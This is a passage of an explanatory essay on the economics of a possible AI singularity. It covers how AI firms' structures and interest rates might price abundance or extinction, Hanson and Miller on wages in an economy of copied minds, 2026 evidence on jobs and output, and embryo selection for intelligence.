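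Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. That would be a mild form of the pressure Miller described, since investors would be paying less for a firm because it had promised to consider other people's interests as well as theirs.

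OpenAI came closer to putting Foom into a contract. It warned investors in its for-profit subsidiary to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI (2019) had already said that its investor paperwork began with big purple boxes stating that the company's mission came before investors' stakes. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a related company, opens with a notice that the company might never make a profit.

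By Miller's reasoning, the warning about money gave nobody a reason to choose a different investment, since the index fund would be worthless too. The cap on returns mattered more, because it limited what investors could gain from Riches. OpenAI has since dropped the cap. Under an arrangement announced in October 2025, all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises with the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The non-profit held 26 percent. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible stock-market listing in June 2026 but had made no final decision on timing.

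Some of the money for AI comes from lenders, who get no share of Riches. Suppose someone lends $100 at 10 percent interest to the firm in the example, which has no other income. Even under Plan B the loan is worth only $55, about half as much as the index fund, so a lender who believed those odds would refuse.

Yet large cloud companies have issued bonds to build data centres for AI. These companies have other businesses, so they may be able to repay their lenders even if nobody builds an AGI. In Miller's terms, a selfish lender to them has to worry about Unsuccessful but not about Foom, because repayment would be worth nothing after Foom anyway.

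### Saving before a singularity

Miller's asteroid bet compares one investment with another, but people who think money may soon lose its value can also spend it now. Joshua Fox reported in *Planning for the End of the Era* (2011) that Miller expected people to spend freely as the singularity approached instead of saving for retirement. Interest rates would then rise.

Fox found that other futurists drew different conclusions. Followers of Kurzweil might invest heavily at once, because owners of capital would gain as computers replaced workers. People who expected to live for centuries would need larger savings, and might buy an annuity before insurance companies realized how long customers would live. Employees of the Singularity Institute had no retirement savings plan.

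Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used reasoning like Miller's to work out what financial markets expect. They started from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the return on safe lending after inflation. With extinction risk written out separately, it is roughly:

real interest rate = time preference + yearly extinction risk + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

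Time preference is impatience. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how much people dislike being poor now and rich later. If impatience is 1 percent, aversion is 1 and nobody fears extinction, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which some economists think advanced AI could bring, raises the rate to 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but people see a 10 percent yearly chance of extinction, the rate is about 13 percent.

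The prospect of either abundance or extinction raises interest rates because it makes saving less attractive. People who expect to be far richer next year want to spend some of that wealth today, and people who expect to be dead have nothing to save for. Fewer people lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

Some evidence supports both effects. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. Nobody can measure how fear of extinction has changed over time, so in an earlier online post Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked at evidence about individuals instead. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

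At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent. The post concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone could profit by betting that rates would rise. But that rate predates GPT-4, so it doesn't reflect what lenders have learned since.

Interest rates may be a better measure than share prices of how much investors fear a Foom. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices because extra money is useless after either, as in Miller's chapter. In their model, the price of a risky asset relative to a safe one depends only on worlds where neither has happened. Comparing an AI firm's shares with a government bond therefore can't reveal how much investors fear extinction, though the bond's yield might.

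Andrews and Farboodi looked at American government bonds around the dates when five AI companies released major models in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and were still down 15 trading days later. Under a simple version of their economic model, the releases made investors expect slower growth, or think doom and bliss less likely, or both. Miller had expected interest rates to rise as the singularity approached. But the study covers fewer than twenty releases, and yields began falling before the release dates, perhaps because some experts had early access.

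The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, extra money could stay valuable however rich everyone becomes. In that case, expecting abundance would not affect rates, though expecting extinction still would.

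*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a reason for people to save more instead of spending freely. AI takes over work, and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth before then. Interest rates still rise, to between 10 and 16 percent in the main scenarios, compared with about 3 percent without that competition.

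A moderate real rate is therefore hard to interpret. With impatience at 1 percent and aversion at 1, a rate of 3 percent fits either growth of 2 percent with no fear of extinction or growth of 1 percent with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Heavy borrowing by AI companies could also push rates up without anyone expecting a singularity. A low rate is more informative because it is hard to explain if most lenders expect an explosion soon. It also lets people who expect a singularity borrow cheaply, but anyone who borrows to spend on pleasure needs the singularity to arrive before the loan falls due.

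## What would copied minds and smarter people do to wages?

Skilled workers earn good money partly because skill is slow to produce. Each new accountant needs about twenty years to grow up and several more to study. In chapter 13, Miller asks what happens to pay once a firm can copy a trained accountant. Hanson, the chapter's main influence, had made his case to general readers in 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

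### A skilled worker for a dollar an hour

If human accountants charge $40 an hour and an emulation of a good one costs $1 an hour to run, including computer rental and electricity, the first company to own a copy can charge $39 and keep nearly all of it. But its rivals can make copies too, and they will undercut one another until the price is close to $1. Human accountants will then have to work for about $1 an hour as well, unless their clients will pay extra for a person.

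Economists usually answer fears of this kind with comparative advantage. Someone who is worse at every job can still find work, because the better worker's time is limited and is best spent elsewhere. This argument is much weaker if anyone can add another copy for $1 an hour, because the copies' time is then hardly limited. A person who works half as fast as a copy at the job that suits him best can't earn more than about 50 cents an hour.

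Competition also reduces the profit on each copy, so the lasting gains go to the owners of whatever stays scarce. Hanson named real estate and the businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines. He expected these owners' wealth to grow about as fast as the economy, which he thought might double in a week to a month instead of 15 years. Even with one doubling a year, $10,000 in shares would grow to about $10 million in ten years. Someone without shares would be trying to live on a dollar an hour while bidding against the copies for land and electricity. Hanson thought a small part of the new wealth could keep everyone in comfort, but market forces would not make the owners share it.

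Miller thought machines could raise wages as well as lower them. He pictured human tasks as land and the tasks that machines do better as a rising ocean. When the water rises, some workers lose their jobs, but the work that stays dry becomes more valuable. Cars cut the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of machinists and car designers, and up to 2008 the winners from such changes had mostly outweighed the losers. Emulations would be different because they would have close to human ability at nearly everything. Much human work would lie on a single plateau, so a small further rise would flood it all at once. A few peaks might remain, such as serving or entertaining rich people who want a human being, and wages there could even go up.

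### The lives of the copies

According to Hanson, Miller writes mostly about what emulations would mean for ordinary humans. He does note that many emulations could die of poverty or obsolescence, and he once uses the word "dystopian", but he reaches no overall verdict.

Carl Shulman had explained how such deaths might happen in a guest post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. When pay equals running costs, a copy without savings cannot pay any more for its hardware. If a new model does 5 percent more work an hour, it can offer $1.05 for hardware that the old one can only just afford at $1. The old copy then loses its computer and dies unless someone pays to store it or run it elsewhere. Even education is a danger, because an investor can pay to train one copy and then duplicate it, which puts its untrained twins out of work.

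Shulman doubted that minds with human drives would accept eviction without resisting. Yudkowsky had already written that it "does not seem historically realistic" for copies to put up with such treatment for more than a week. The dollar-an-hour wage therefore depends on law enforcement as well as economics, because someone has to carry out the evictions.

### "Billion Dollar Bots"

Miller's post in the 2008 debate was about the years before copies become cheap. He called them "bots" and pointed out that better hardware can make up for worse software, so the first one might run on billions of dollars' worth of computers. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computing power for a thousand hours and use roughly $3 billion of hardware, long enough to prove that the bot worked. He thought firms and rich individuals would do this at a loss for a place in the history books.

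Miller guessed that the first bot might need ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. Running it for a thousand hours would then produce 100 hours of thought, at $3 million per hour of thought. To compete with a $40-an-hour accountant, the bot's price would have to halve about 16 times, which takes about 32 years if computing costs halve every two years. That arithmetic isn't in Miller's post, and better software would shorten the wait. But it shows why he separated the first bot from the cheap one, and that people would see the change coming long before it affected their pay.

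Miller wrote, "Bot expectations will radically change the world." He thought governments would spend trillions of dollars on the race to build bots. He argued that the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make the bots safe, but that each would gain by rushing, whatever the other did. Hanson replied that Miller was assuming people would treat the situation as total war, when there need not be a race at all. Miller told him to consider what John von Neumann would have done, since von Neumann had wanted to strike the Soviet Union first.

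### The AI that arrived instead

In 2008 Hanson guessed that copying a brain was the best chance of building human-level machine intelligence within a century. He cited a project that had modelled about 10,000 neurons in a rat's brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, but a human brain has about 86 billion. To turn a map into an emulation, the builders also need to know how every relevant type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and Hanson expected learning this to take longer than developing the scanning or the hardware.

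The machines now competing for office work are programs trained on data, not emulations. The publisher's description of Miller's book has "billions of cheap AIs" pushing wages to almost nothing, but it almost certainly refers to emulations, because, as Hanson noted, Miller imagines large numbers of machine minds only in that form.

The part of the argument about price applies well to trained models. They are software, so copies cost little beyond the computers they run on, and competing sellers push the price towards that cost. If one company has a model that nobody can match, it can charge more, and human pay only has to fall to the price that company sets.

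The plateau doesn't carry over so easily to trained models. An emulated accountant could do everything the original did, including calm a worried client, but a trained model may know more tax law than any accountant and still be no use in a meeting. Such models take over some tasks completely and make the related tasks they can't do more valuable, and many jobs contain both kinds.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with about 35 when he chaired it under President Obama. He thought AI could easily do 95 percent of the junior job he had held there under President Clinton. The other 5 percent involved things like finding the economist Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after a spill. But he thought AI couldn't have done his job as chair, which was mostly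 meetings, speeches, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

Furman divides jobs by the kind of work involved, not by talent or seniority. He thinks most junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office where people run meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old office. He offers almost no data and calls his view "not so obviously wrong". His estimate also concerns the work his old office used to do, and a president may want more analysis if it becomes nearly free.

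In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy. They argue that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, and that it is very hard to know which occupations will do well, which is a problem for any book that offers career advice. But they don't rule out Miller's outcome, and they consider one future in which human labour is completely obsolete.

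### Jobs and output in 2026

If cheap copies were replacing workers on a large scale, output would be growing much faster and nearly all income would be going to the owners of capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve signs of such a change. In July 2026 it rated six neutral, including output and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence and two strong evidence. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

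One of the two strong signs is a rise in capital's share of income, which Miller's scenario predicts more clearly than anything else. But that share is continuing an old upward trend, and the lab's method deliberately counts the persistence of such trends as evidence. Another of the lab's measures is a better test of an economy of copied minds. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would be close to 100% if machines were building machines almost unaided, but it is flat or falling slightly.

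Employment looked much the same. Ingram quotes *MIT Technology Review* from May 2026 on whether research showed AI eliminating white-collar work: "The short answer is: No." But averages can hide damage to particular groups. In a 2025 paper from the Stanford lab, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Furman says he is worried about "certain pockets of the labor market" and links to the lab's August 2026 update.

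On LessWrong in 2026, Miller suggested why beginners might suffer first. Training takes a while and firing is costly, so businesses may look ahead and not fill new jobs. If a graduate needs two years to become useful and her manager expects AI to be able to do the job in three, hiring her pays off for only one year. The job can then disappear before any AI can do it. This explanation applies the reasoning of "Billion Dollar Bots" to hiring. It is hard to test because firms that are nervous about the economy also stop hiring beginners first.

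Miller himself has become more pessimistic about jobs. In the Emerj interview, some time after the book, he gave the standard economist's answer that cheap robots leave customers with more money to spend, which creates other jobs. He also thought unskilled work was easier to automate, which fits badly with Furman's account of what AI can do now. On Khan's podcast he expected people to change careers every five years or so as jobs became redundant. By 2026 he had written an article on "why AI is going to destroy most jobs". LessWrong automatically rejected it because he had written it with AI's help. Miller protested that failing to use AI well would undermine "either my argument or my claim to expertise".

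Miller doesn't regard the end of work as a disaster in itself. His remarks to Emerj suggest what he meant by the "honorable unemployment" that Danaylov singled out. He said people are wrong to assume that having no work is bad for them, and that being able to choose whether to work would be a great outcome. In a dollar-an-hour economy, people who own shares in the machines would have that choice. Everyone else would have it only if a government taxed the owners and distributed the money.

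### Smarter people

A company can rent a copied mind and pay it next to nothing. Enhancement would affect wages very differently, at least at first, because a person who becomes smarter owns the extra ability and can sell it.

Miller places his hopes in drugs, brain training and genetic selection. According to the publisher's summary, the drugs would add about a percentage point to world growth. That is a big gain by ordinary standards, since income slightly more than doubles in 40 years at 2 percent a year but more than triples at 3 percent. The extra growth is still tiny compared with growth in Hanson's economy of copies, and it might be temporary. If a pill gradually made everyone 10 percent more productive over a decade, growth would be about a point higher for that decade and then return to normal, unless smarter researchers kept finding ideas faster.

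The fall in worldwide inequality predicted in the summary is plausible if cheap remedies repair the damage poverty does to the mind, because the people with the most damage would gain the most. An expensive treatment that raises healthy people's intelligence above its natural level would increase inequality if the rich bought it first.

Embryo selection is the enhancement with the clearest arithmetic. A couple having fertility treatment produces several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted IQ. Gwern Branwen worked out in 2016 how much the best of ten could gain:

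15 × √(0.33 / 2) × 1.54 ≈ 9 IQ points

IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 15 points. The 0.33 is the share of the variation in IQ that common genetic differences might explain. Gwern halved it because embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much as unrelated people. The square root turns variation back into points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

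Nine points was an upper bound with the genetic data of the time, because it assumed a test that captured the whole 33 percent. A test that captured 5 percent would give less than four points. Choosing from twenty embryos instead of ten raises the upper bound by only about two points. The calculation also assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which often doesn't happen.

Companies now sell the service. Orchid, the sponsor of Khan's episode, advertises whole-genome screening of embryos for hundreds of conditions. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that another company, Heliospect Genomics, was marketing predictions of intelligence at up to $50,000 for 100 embryos and claiming a gain of more than six IQ points. By Gwern's formula, gaining six points by choosing among ten embryos would require a test that explains about 13 percent of the variation in IQ, so the figure isn't absurd.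 But it is a prediction, and it can't be checked against the abilities of children selected this way until they grow up, which will take many years.

That delay is the main problem for Miller's hopes. A child whose parents select an embryo in 2026 will start work in the late 2040s, but Miller expects AI to pass human intelligence by about 2030. If he is right about AI, nine extra IQ points will do little to raise that child's wages.

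Miller told Khan that he was satisfied with the book's predictions about computing but disappointed by how modest the advances in human biology had been. They discussed whether the science or the ethics and politics around it had limited progress. Miller still finished by arguing for a programme to clone von Neumann and Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore. Cloning would reproduce nearly all of a person's genes, whereas embryo selection only picks among the mixtures that two parents happen to produce. But a clone would start as a baby and have to learn mathematics from the beginning, while an emulation of von Neumann would start with everything he knew.
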